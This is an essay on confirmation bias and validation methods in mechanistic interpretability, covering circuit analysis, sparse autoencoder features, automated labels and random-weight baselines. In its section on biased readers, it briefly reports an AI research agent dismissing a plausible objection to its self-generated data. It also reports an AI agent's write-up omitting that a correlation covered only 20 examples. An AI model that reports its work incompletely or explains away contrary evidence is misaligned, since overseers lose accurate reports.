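# Confirmation Bias in Interpreting Neural Network Circuits, and What Intelligence Analysis Can Offer

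## How circuits are read, and where confirmation bias can enter

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs. Engineers design the training procedure but do not write the finished program, so researchers have to work out how it operates by measuring and intervening on its internals. Much of the motivation comes from safety. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask in their survey of the methods, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, whether understanding how models work makes them safer.

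Researchers look at a pattern of activity inside a network and interpret it, saying for example that it stands for French text or that it copies a name from earlier in the sentence. Some convincing interpretations have turned out to be wrong, and others have turned out to be one of many that fit the evidence equally well. Intelligence analysts have a similar problem with partial reports about other countries' weapons and plans, and their agencies have devised structured analytic techniques, which are written procedures that make an analyst's reasoning explicit and open to challenge. How much these techniques could help interpretability researchers depends on what causes their mistakes. One possible cause is confirmation bias, the habit of seeking, reading or weighing evidence in ways that favour what one already believes, but a perfectly fair-minded researcher would have made some of the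 same mistakes.

### A sentence about Mary and John

Take a small language model and the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". A competent model continues with "Mary". It processes the text as tokens, which are roughly words, and at each token and each layer it holds a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Those numbers are its activations. In a transformer, the design behind modern language models, every layer adds its results to a running total. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write the total after layer ℓ as

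h(ℓ) = h(0) + the sum, over layers 1 to ℓ, of (attention output + MLP output)

Here h(0) is the token's starting representation. Attention mostly moves information between positions in the text. The MLP is a block that works on each position separately, and it mostly transforms the information already there. Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can ask how much each part contributed to "Mary".

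A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that a researcher takes to stand for something. Single neurons make poor features, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A direction is a fixed way of weighting all the numbers at once, so that the weighted sum comes out large when, say, a person's name is present. To find such directions, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the activations x as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary:

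x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction, each f is the strength of that direction at this token, and b is a constant. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalises the use of many features, so nearly all the f's are zero at any given token. At the second "John", a handful might be active. The autoencoder produces only the directions and strengths, so a person or another language model has to write the label "name that has occurred before".

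A circuit is a small part of the network's computation that is said to produce a particular behaviour. Researchers draw it as a diagram whose nodes are components or features and whose arrows show information passing between them. An attribution graph is one such diagram, computed for a single prompt on an approximate copy of the model. For the Mary sentence, a circuit might consist of some attention heads (the separate units inside an attention layer) that detect the repeated "John" and others that copy the name that occurs only once.

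Researchers test such a story by intervening on the model. Ablation removes or blanks a part, such as those heads, to see whether the model still prefers "Mary". Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. If the sentence is changed so that Mary gives the drink, the model should answer "John". Suppose researchers score each run by how much the model prefers "Mary" to "John", and the original sentence scores +3 and the altered one −3. They then run the altered sentence again, overwriting one head's activations with those from the original run. If the score rises to +1, the patch has recovered four of the six points between the two runs, and the head looks important.

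### What the researcher decides along the way

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into decomposing the network, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. An actual circuit study involves more decisions than that.

Circuit analysis begins with a behaviour, and the name the researcher gives it is already a guess. "Finding the recipient" and "avoiding the name just repeated" would both produce "Mary" in this example. The researcher also picks a network. Most circuit analysis studies a single model, often at a single saved point in its training, according to *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), which calls for more research on how training produces mechanisms. Researchers like to build prompts from templates, because a patch needs two sentences that match word for word except in one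 place, but the template itself can affect the result. *What Does a Bias Head Measure* (2026) examined a score for attributing a model's social bias to particular attention heads, and found that the score depended mostly on which prompt was used.

To find the components, researchers must also choose what to replace the original activations with and what scale to measure the effect on. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which patching results varied with both choices. Each option may be defensible, but a researcher who tries four and reports only the one with the tidiest picture has made a selection that readers can't see.

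Labelling leaves the most room for judgment. Testing should leave the least, but researchers still have to choose the test and decide what counts as passing. Hu and colleagues note that later parts of the network may compensate for an ablated head, so a researcher can easily excuse a failed prediction when ablation has no effect. A well-chosen test can still prove a researcher wrong. *What Does a Bias Head Measure* predicted that response length would distort its measurements, as it had in related work, and called the correlational evidence for this "overwhelming". Its intervention experiment then contradicted the prediction.

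The last step is the written account, where selection is hardest to detect. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) evaluated interpretability research by running the code as well as reading the report. In one report, an AI research agent measured a circuit's performance with a correlation but did not mention that it had computed the correlation on only the first 20 examples.

### Three numbers and a rule

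*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) reports the classic experiment on how people test their guesses. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with their reasons, and after each set Wason told them whether it fit. They were to announce a rule only when they were highly confident. The correct rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

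Six students got the rule right at their first announcement. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced any. The usual wrong answer was "increasing intervals of two", which students had supported with sets such as 8, 10, 12. Students whose first announcement was wrong had tried an average of 3.7 sets before making it, compared with 8 for those who were right, and had far less often tried a set that clashed with their own stated reasons. After a student was told that a rule was wrong, in more than half the cases the student's next set still fitted it. Three students announced the same rule again in different words, apparently believing it to be new. Wason could tell the students they were mistaken, but he wrote that "in real life there is no authority to pronounce judgement on inferences". Researchers interpreting a circuit have no such authority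 either.

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, thought this too harsh on the students. They argued that people follow a positive test strategy, examining cases where they expect the property to occur or know it has occurred. The strategy failed in Wason's task because the rule was any increasing numbers, so no set that went up by two could get a "no". If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", the same student could have tried 1, 3, 5, a positive test of "increasing by two", and learned that the guess was wrong. Sets that didn't go up by two would not have revealed the mistake, because they would all have got the "no" the student expected.

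They also worked out when positive tests are the better bet. Let p be the share of all cases that have the property, and suppose the hypothesis picks out about the same share. Let z⁺ be the chance that a case fitting the hypothesis lacks the property, and z⁻ the chance that a case not fitting it has the property. Then

z⁺ ≈ z⁻ × (1 − p) / p

For a property found in one case in a hundred, a positive test is 99 times as likely as a negative one to find a counterexample. For example, testing people without the supposed risk factors for a rare disease is a slow way to discover that those risk factors are wrong. Positive testing is therefore often sensible, and people run into trouble when they keep using it in settings that don't suit it.

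Klayman and Ha also describe a variant of Wason's task in which Tweney and colleagues changed only the feedback, calling increasing sets "DAX" and all others "MED" instead of answering yes or no. Participants ran even fewer negative tests than usual but did much better, because they treated MED as a second rule and tested that positively too.

Confirmation bias in the wider sense covers how people interpret evidence as well as how they look for it. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of the psychological research, uses the term for selectivity that is mostly unwitting, unlike that of a defence lawyer who knowingly builds a one-sided case. People can show this bias even when they have no stake in the answer. In one study the review describes, two groups watched the same videotape of a child taking a test. The group that believed the child came from a wealthy background rated her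 performance above her grade level, and the other group rated it below.

Nickerson attributes part of confirmation bias to the neglect of diagnosticity, which can be expressed as the probability of an observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. When this ratio is 1, the observation should not change anyone's confidence in the hypothesis. People tend to consider only the first probability. In experiments with coloured beads drawn from a bag, a draw raised people's confidence in a guess even when it was equally likely under the guess and its alternative.

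### Labelling a feature is a positive test

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes the most basic way to find out what a unit in a network responds to, which is to collect the inputs that activate it most. The researcher then asks what those inputs have in common. Klayman and Ha wrote about people, but their scheme fits this procedure closely. The researcher takes cases known to have the property (inputs that activate the unit) and checks whether they match the hypothesis (the label).

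Suppose the twenty passages that most strongly activate one feature in the Mary model all contain a person's first name, and the reader labels the feature "first names". If the feature actually responds only to names that have already occurred in the passage, all twenty passages still fit the label, and so will the next twenty. The presence of a first name in each passage has a diagnostic ratio of 1, so it does not favor either label. The reader will discover the error only by writing sentences in which a name appears for the first time and seeing that the feature does not activate. This is also a positive test, but it starts from the label and checks the feature's response. A label can also be too narrow. The same feature might respond more weakly to place names, none of which reach the top twenty, and the reader would have to sample passages from the whole range of activation to find them.

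Because the procedure shows only one kind of counterexample, an open-minded, honest reader who follows it faithfully will reach the same label as a stubborn or dishonest one.

### The reader, the method and the evidence

It helps, then, to keep apart three sources of bad readings, since each has a different remedy.

One is a biased reader, who could have found the mistake but did not look, or looked and explained it away. This reader can be an AI agent. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes one that declared a hypothesis refuted on data it had generated itself. In its discussion, the agent asked whether those data might be harder than real ones, called this "plausible", and dismissed it for three irrelevant reasons. An earlier, easier version of its data had given a score of 100%. The task did not involve circuits, but AI agents now write interpretability reports too. A written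 procedure might help against this sort of error, as might a second person with a different hypothesis.

A misleading method is a separate problem from confirmation bias. Saliency maps are pictures that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. Leavitt and Morcos recount that in 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced all of a network's learned parameters with random ones and found that many saliency methods produced nearly the same maps as before. Several of the maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which does not depend on any network. Researchers needed a null model, a comparison system known to lack the mechanism in question, to discover this. Looking at the maps impartially would not have revealed it. Bias may still have contributed earlier, because edges look meaningful to people, and someone who sees a map highlight a cat's ears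 has little reason to check it.

The remaining source is evidence that fits more than one explanation, which statisticians call a failure of identifiability. For example, the patch that recovered four of six points was scored by the preference for "Mary" over "John", so a head that promotes "Mary" and a head that suppresses "John" would produce the same number. Scoring the two names separately would distinguish them. Hu and colleagues make the general point that one intervention effect can fit several accounts of what a component does. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions* (2026) cites a finding that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder are missing from a smaller one trained on the same data, which makes it hard to call either set of features the network's own. Where no measurement exists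 to separate the explanations, the researcher has to make a weaker claim that all of them support.

### An old complaint

Calls for stricter testing predate most work on language-model circuits. Leavitt and Morcos argued in 2020 that interpretability research relied too heavily on intuition, and that visualisations could act as a "Rorschach test" that reinforces a researcher's biases. They also doubted that a neuron with an obvious meaning must matter to the network. An earlier study had found a neuron that tracked the sentiment of text, but when later researchers ablated it, the network detected sentiment about as well as before.

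As a remedy, they proposed writing hypotheses that could be proven wrong, and they showed how by improving a bad one in stages. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks function can't be proven wrong, because it's unclear what "foundation" rules out. The claim that such neurons exist can be, but confirming it would mean little. A better version predicts that removing these neurons lowers accuracy. The strongest version names a feature, such as curves, and predicts that accuracy will fall on images of round objects in proportion to how selective the removed neurons were. It also includes a rival hypothesis that the network relies on directions spread across many neurons, in which case deleting those directions should lower accuracy more.

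Researchers were still asking for this in 2026. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, says that a sceptic cannot tell a researcher who has found a mechanism from one who has "fit a story to noise", and it sets numerical pass marks before the analysis begins. The disclosure paper says researchers should state the assumptions behind every causal claim and test at least one of them. It notes that a well-known 2023 study, which used patching to find a circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John, did not state its assumptions.

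### Has anyone measured the bias?

Reviews mention confirmation bias; *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), for example, lists it with cherry-picking among the things that make networks look more interpretable than they are. Few studies have directly measured how interpretability researchers read their own evidence, and the most closely related work concerns other people and other tools.

The most useful study is by Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*. They gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000, along with one of two popular tools that chart how much each input counts towards a prediction. The researchers had planted problems in the data. For example, they had replaced the true age with 38 for a tenth of the high earners, which made predicted income jump at that age. Four of the 11 participants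 noticed this. On average, participants caught 2.5 of six issues, but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant said of the jump at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and added that it made sense.

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These respondents rated the model as less reasonable than did those who saw the true charts, but they were just as confident in the explanations, no more likely to voice suspicion, and just as willing to deploy the model. One of them fluently explained a scrambled chart in terms of education, marriage and private-sector work.

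Other studies address the question less directly. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) collected accounts from 22 practitioners of how they use interpretability at work, which are evidence about practice more than about accuracy. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) studied material closer to circuits. It measured how much explanations built from sparse autoencoder features help someone judge whether a model has learned a bias from toxic comments, and found that the available information increased up to the third feature and then levelled off. However, it used a language model in place of a human judge.

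It is uncertain how far Kaur's result applies to circuit research, and there are reasons to expect either a weaker or a stronger effect there. Circuit researchers know their tools well, and Kaur and colleagues found that experienced participants were less accepting of nonsensical charts. But the data scientists were judging a stranger's model for a gift card, whereas circuit researchers usually judge their own hypotheses, with a publication at stake, and Nickerson's review does not refute the old belief that bias grows with personal stake. A comparable experiment would give circuit researchers a diagram with its feature labels shuffled and count how many object.

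## A BERT neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google discovered by accident how misleading a list of top-activating examples can be (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021). They were looking for neurons with clear meanings in BERT, a language model that Google had released in 2018. Their first experiments, on a single dataset, went well, but many of the meanings they found disappeared when they tried to confirm them on a second.

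The main example is neuron 221 in the final layer. Among Quora questions, it activated most strongly on those asking what a song means. Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date, such as one about the day an RAF pilot rammed a German bomber. In a collection of online novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. The model was the same each time. Someone who had looked only at Quora would have had good reason to label the neuron "song titles".

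### The annotation experiment

The team ran 624,712 sentences through BERT from four datasets: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering collection, a random sample of Wikipedia, and the novels. BERT puts a special marker at the start of each sentence, and the team used the 768 activations at that marker, one per neuron, as a summary of the sentence, called its embedding. To find a neuron's top-activating sentences in a dataset, they took the ten sentences with the highest activations for that neuron. They did the same for random directions, ranking sentences by a randomly weighted sum of all 768 activations.

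Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences and noted any property that at least three shared. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top-activating or randomly chosen.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 20 of 25 | 2 | 3 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 27 of 33 | 6 | 0 |
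| Random draw | 4 of 29 | 11 | 14 |

Across the four datasets, each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average. A neuron with one stable meaning would normally show only one, so changes of meaning must have been common. The paper does not count the neurons that changed, however, and the average may overstate the problem a little, because a single set of ten sentences can share two patterns.

The random directions produced patterns about as often as the neurons did (82% against 80%), although nobody had any reason to think those directions meant anything. Finding a pattern in a top-ten list is therefore almost no evidence that the direction is special to the network. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* ran this comparison inside a trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) discusses a stricter comparison, in which the network itself has random weights.

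### Where the patterns came from

Bolukbasi and colleagues blame narrow datasets, the geometry of the embedding space and the annotators themselves.

The datasets occupy separate regions of the embedding space, and a linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from using only its embedding. Sorting the novels by neuron 221 returns sentences at the outer edge of the novels' region, and sorting the Quora questions returns sentences at the outer edge of theirs. These two sets of sentences need not have anything in common. Taking the neuron's meaning from the dataset with the strongest activations doesn't always work, because when the team compared datasets in pairs, the activation ranges of the two top tens overlapped 38% of the time. Even when one dataset had clearly stronger activations, a fifth dataset might have had stronger ones still.

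This explains why the patterns differ, but not why they appear at all. The team argues that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours. A cluster of maths questions can lie furthest along a direction even if maths does not become steadily more common along it. To test this, the team compared how close the top ten sentences were to one another with how close each was to its nearest neighbours, on a scale where 1 means the two sets of distances match. The score averaged 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not. The overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004), but both scores are near zero, and the difference missed the usual 5% threshold in two of the four datasets. Clustering probably contributes to the illusion, but this is weak evidence that it explains most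 of it.

Some directions did have a stable meaning. The team divided each dataset into five bands by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from band to band. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed one in all four datasets, but that is still far more than chance would produce across four datasets. The words involved most often were common ones such as "can", "is" and "that", which are easy to miss in a list of ten sentences.

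The annotators also saw patterns in noise. At least one of them found a pattern in 15 of the 29 random draws, and individual annotators averaged between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per set. However, they did not know which sets were random, and when both had to agree, the rate for random draws fell to 14% while the rate for neurons stayed at 80%. Most of the illusion would therefore have appeared to an unbiased reader too.

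### What a top-twenty list leaves out

Top-activating examples can mislead within a single dataset too. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows a feature from a news classifier whose strongest examples centre on words such as "bombs" and "weapons". Its weaker examples include "troops", "threat" and "states". Suppose a researcher reads the top 20 passages for a feature like this one and labels it "nuclear weapons", and suppose the full counts, which are invented here, look like this:

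| Activation | Passages | About nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 to 8 | 350 | 140 |
| Above 0 but below 4 | 1,600 | 80 |
| All activating passages | 2,000 | 270 |

The label fits all of the top 20 passages but only 270 (13.5%) of the 2,000 that activate the feature. If the corpus contains 900 passages about nuclear weapons, the feature is also inactive on 630 of them.

As with the "first names" label, the list omits the passages that could prove this label wrong. These are passages about other subjects that activate the feature too weakly to rank, and nuclear passages that don't activate it.

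*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) found that the highest range of activation accounts for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, so the weaker activations should not be dismissed as noise. It also found that the inputs behind lower activations are often very different from the top examples, which do not reliably predict them.

### Labels written by language models

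A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may have tens or hundreds of thousands of features, too many for people to label by hand. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each label by asking GPT-4 to predict the neuron's activations from the label alone, then correlating the predictions with the real activations. Researchers now also use automatic labels for SAE features, including those in attribution graphs.

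Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the labels with scores of at least 0.8, which only 0.6% of the neurons reached. For each label, they collected sentences containing things that fit it, and other sentences that activated the neuron. On average, the neuron activated on 64% of the sentences that fit its label, and 50% of the sentences that activated it fit the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday. Among these 300, labels with higher GPT-4 scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

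Huang and colleagues show how a bad label can earn a perfect score. GPT-4's predictions covered ten passages, five top-activating and five random. Take a neuron that activates only on "2000", with the label "years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but only a passage containing "2001" can reveal it. If a fraction q of passages contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is

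1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q

If one passage in 10,000 contains "2001", the test will miss the error about 1,999 times in 2,000.

They also used activation patching to test whether the model used the neurons as the labels implied. They gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the activations of its "year" neurons with the values those neurons had taken for 2000. If those neurons carried the year, the model should answer 2001. On most such tasks, patching neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels had about as much effect as patching neurons chosen at random. Patching neurons whose activity correlated with the concept had much more effect, but it took hundreds of them. This result concerns single neurons in an old model, and many researchers have since moved to SAE features in the hope of finding cleaner units.

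### Changing the input

Newer studies test SAE features by changing the text and seeing whether the feature still activates. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, asked a language model to write new passages resembling a feature's activating examples, without showing it any label. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) activated on half or fewer of the new passages, a serious failure that their original examples could not reveal. Human judges, who did not know which passages were which, rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its real examples, and they gave 83% of the real examples the same rating. The study left out rare features and those that did not activate reliably on shortened passages, so the failure rate across all features may be higher.

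Li, Srinivas and colleagues made smaller changes to the input text in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), first titled *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*. Replacing one word with a synonym changed about 30% of the most active features. Words chosen to disrupt the features had a larger effect, even though simple classifiers could still identify the general topic from the model's own activations. These results cast doubt on summarising a text by listing its active features, but less on the labels of individual features, because the synonyms never switched on or off any of the features the team tracked.

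Translation is a stronger test. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested features that had labels describing content, such as "Olympic athletes", and that activated on a sentence in both English and Russian. In a late layer, these features failed to activate on 7% of reworded English sentences and 30% of Serbian translations. They failed more often on Serbian in Cyrillic (35%) than in Latin script (26%), a difference that meaning cannot explain because the two alphabets convert exactly into each other. Karne notes that selecting features by their response to English and Russian exaggerates the gap between English and Serbian, but this does not affect the comparison between alphabets.

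Labels for abstract abilities have been the least reliable. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined features that activated more on written-out reasoning than on ordinary web text. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of them also activated when the researchers inserted a few associated words into ordinary text. A language model looked for counterexamples to 248 of the remaining features and concluded that none was a genuine reasoning feature. The word-insertion result is more persuasive, because the counterexample test is so strict that a feature that tracked reasoning well but imperfectly could fail it.

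A high-scoring label can also mislead a circuit study. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) examined why GPT-2 Small sometimes fails on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The feature that best separated failures from successes was active in 42 of 61 failures and 3 of 239 successes. Its automatic label, "references to cryptographic keys and key management concepts", scored 96 out of 100. But "the keys" was one of the eight objects that people handed over in the test sentences. The feature probably responds to ordinary keys as well, and a researcher who trusted the label might have looked for a connection with encryption.

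### Remedies in use

The simplest remedy is to sample examples from the whole range of activation. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that this produced significantly better-scoring labels than using top examples alone. Some tests of labels also sample this way. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) follows Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, in drawing its activating examples evenly from ten bands of activation. In the nuclear-weapons example, two passages from each of ten equal bands would include about three that fit the label and 17 that don't, so the researcher would drop the label at once. The sample would still omit the 630 nuclear passages that don't activate the feature.

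Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended using several datasets, which would have caught the "song titles" mistake, but the results can be hard to interpret. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored the same features on four collections of text. A label that fits Wikipedia but not computer code may correctly describe a specialised feature. But the ten features with the best labels also differed between two collections of general web text, with less overlap than chance would give on one common score. Even a fresh random sample from the same collection often reshuffled the top ten, so a change of score between datasets may be only noise.

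In held-out prediction, a model uses the label to predict activations on text that wasn't used to write the label. This tests the label in both directions, but only on the text included, which is how it missed "2001". A language model also usually both writes the label and scores it. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared such scores with human judgment. Among the features that closer inspection found to have no coherent pattern, score thresholds alone classed 58% as well explained. Three experts each judged about 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the other 16,000 or so. The experts were much better at spotting the incoherent features and put the share of well-explained features at 45% to 51%, although the classifier's extension was unreliable for individual features.

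One of the experts read the automatic explanations before the examples, and later reversed three judgments that Kim and colleagues attribute to anchoring. In one case, the explanation was "missing". The expert searched the passages for that idea, found few matches and rejected the explanation, then noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" that fitted it. Anchoring on too literal a reading had led the expert to reject the explanation wrongly. The two experts who read the examples first made no such reversals. Three reversals by one person are weak evidence, but reading the examples first takes no extra work.

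These remedies don't help much if the label is too vague to be proved wrong. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of the GPT-4 labels. One label was "mentions of pizza and related food items", and it is unclear whether an activation on "pasta" would confirm or refute it.

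## Readable features found in networks with random weights

A feature's label can score well even if the network learned nothing. Bolukbasi's random directions, which looked as meaningful as real neurons, were an early sign of this. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested it more strictly in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, labelled the features in the usual way, and got scores similar to those for trained models. The paper was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but the new title, which is about the metrics, is closer to what the evidence supports.

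### Autoencoders on random transformers

The team used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | How it differs from the ordinary model |
|---|---|
| Trained | No difference |
| Step 0 | The copy saved before any training |
| Re-randomised, with embeddings | Random numbers replace every weight, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights |
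| Re-randomised, without embeddings | The same, except that the tables converting tokens to vectors and back stay as trained |
| Control | Trained weights, but each token gets a new random vector every time it occurs |

The first three random versions are null models because they have learned little or nothing about language but still treat each word consistently. In the control, the word "papers" enters the network as a different vector each time, so no feature can activate consistently on it.

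For each autoencoder, a language model labelled 100 randomly chosen features, and the team scored the labels using a method called fuzzing. They marked words in a set of passages, choosing words on which the feature activated in some passages and words on which it did not in others. The language model then used the label to try to tell the correct markings from the incorrect ones. The score is the chance that it ranks a random correct marking above a random incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1.

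In the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Measures of the autoencoder's reconstruction accuracy were also similar for trained and random versions. Random versions of the smallest models scored relatively poorly, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, which is unfortunate because people most want to understand large models.

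The features themselves were different. One from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model activated on "trainers" in passages about a tennis club, medical simulators and Asics shoes. Another activated on "papers", whether the word meant abrasive sheets, academic articles or vehicle documents. A label naming the word would be accurate and score well, but these features activate regardless of what the word means in context.

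To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of the activation that falls on token t in the feature's top examples, the spread, or entropy, is

H = −(sum over tokens of pₜ log₂ pₜ)

A feature that activates only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that activates equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones. In random models, entropy tended to be lower, and features did not become more complex with depth.

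High entropy alone isn't a sign of learning, since the control's features had it in every layer. They activated on unrelated words that no label could describe. Only the trained models had features with both high entropy and high label scores, which activated on many different words that still fit one description. An average label score doesn't distinguish these features from simple ones.

### What a random network keeps

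A random network does not destroy its input. Suppose a vector x is a sum of a few features, x = Dz, with their strengths in z and their directions in D. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces

Wx = (WD)z

The random layer changes the features' directions but not their strengths, so an autoencoder can find the same features after the layer as before it. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, and in small simulations Heap and colleagues found signs that random layers can make data look sparser than it was. They did not determine how much of their result comes from structure in the text and how much from the random layers.

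*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the first explanation. In Pythia-70m, statistical regularities in the text showed up in the activations of both the trained and the untrained model, and training did not make the activations more predictable.

The autoencoder is therefore describing real structure in the text, but a readable label doesn't show that the network learned the feature or uses it. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models, and label scores were never the only evidence for autoencoders. One common test replaces a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and checks whether the model still predicts text well. A random model predicts text badly with or without the replacement, so it can't pass this test.

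Two earlier comparisons did find differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that label scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers, which fits the larger gap in small Pythia models. In 2024 Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues respond that chess differs from language, where most concepts are rare in any given passage; a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. A simpler difference is also that the network has to work out a fork from the positions of several pieces, whereas the word "trainers" is already in the input. If this explains the chess result, readable labels are better evidence of learning when they describe something that can't be identified from any single token.

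Researchers can also check whether a feature reappears when they retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high label scores on a GPT-2 with random weights, but its features did not recur between runs. The paper proposes stability as an additional test, and Barez and colleagues also recommend reporting it. However, a feature that fails to recur may still be genuine. Barez and colleagues note that even in trained models, often fewer than half of the features recur, and that rare features are less stable than common ones.

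### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model as trained and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. First, though, they tested ordinary autoencoders on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. Each data point was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding together about 20 of 3,200 random directions. The autoencoders had the right dictionary size and the right number of active features. The team measured reconstruction by

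explained variance = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the data)

In the more realistic version, some directions occurred much more often than others. All four types of autoencoder reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. With so many directions packed into 100 dimensions, an autoencoder can learn the wrong ones and still reconstruct its inputs nearly correctly.

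TopK keeps a fixed number of features active for every input, and Korznikov and colleagues think this strict limit leaves less room for wrong solutions. The advantage may not extend to language models, where partly random TopK autoencoders again came close to fully trained ones.

For the tests on real activations, the team mainly used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides which features are active and how strongly, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. They built three baselines:

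- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start random and can turn by at most 37 degrees.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders with about 160 active features per token. Probing measures how accurately a classifier identifies a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from one or five features. Causal editing measures whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the city's language.

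| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In a separate test of labels, where guessing would score 0.5, the soft-frozen autoencoder averaged 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

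Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their three baselines match trained autoencoders, but no single baseline does so on every measure. Their headline figures use the best baseline for each measure. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-feature probing, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each comparison used only three runs, so some may have missed real differences.

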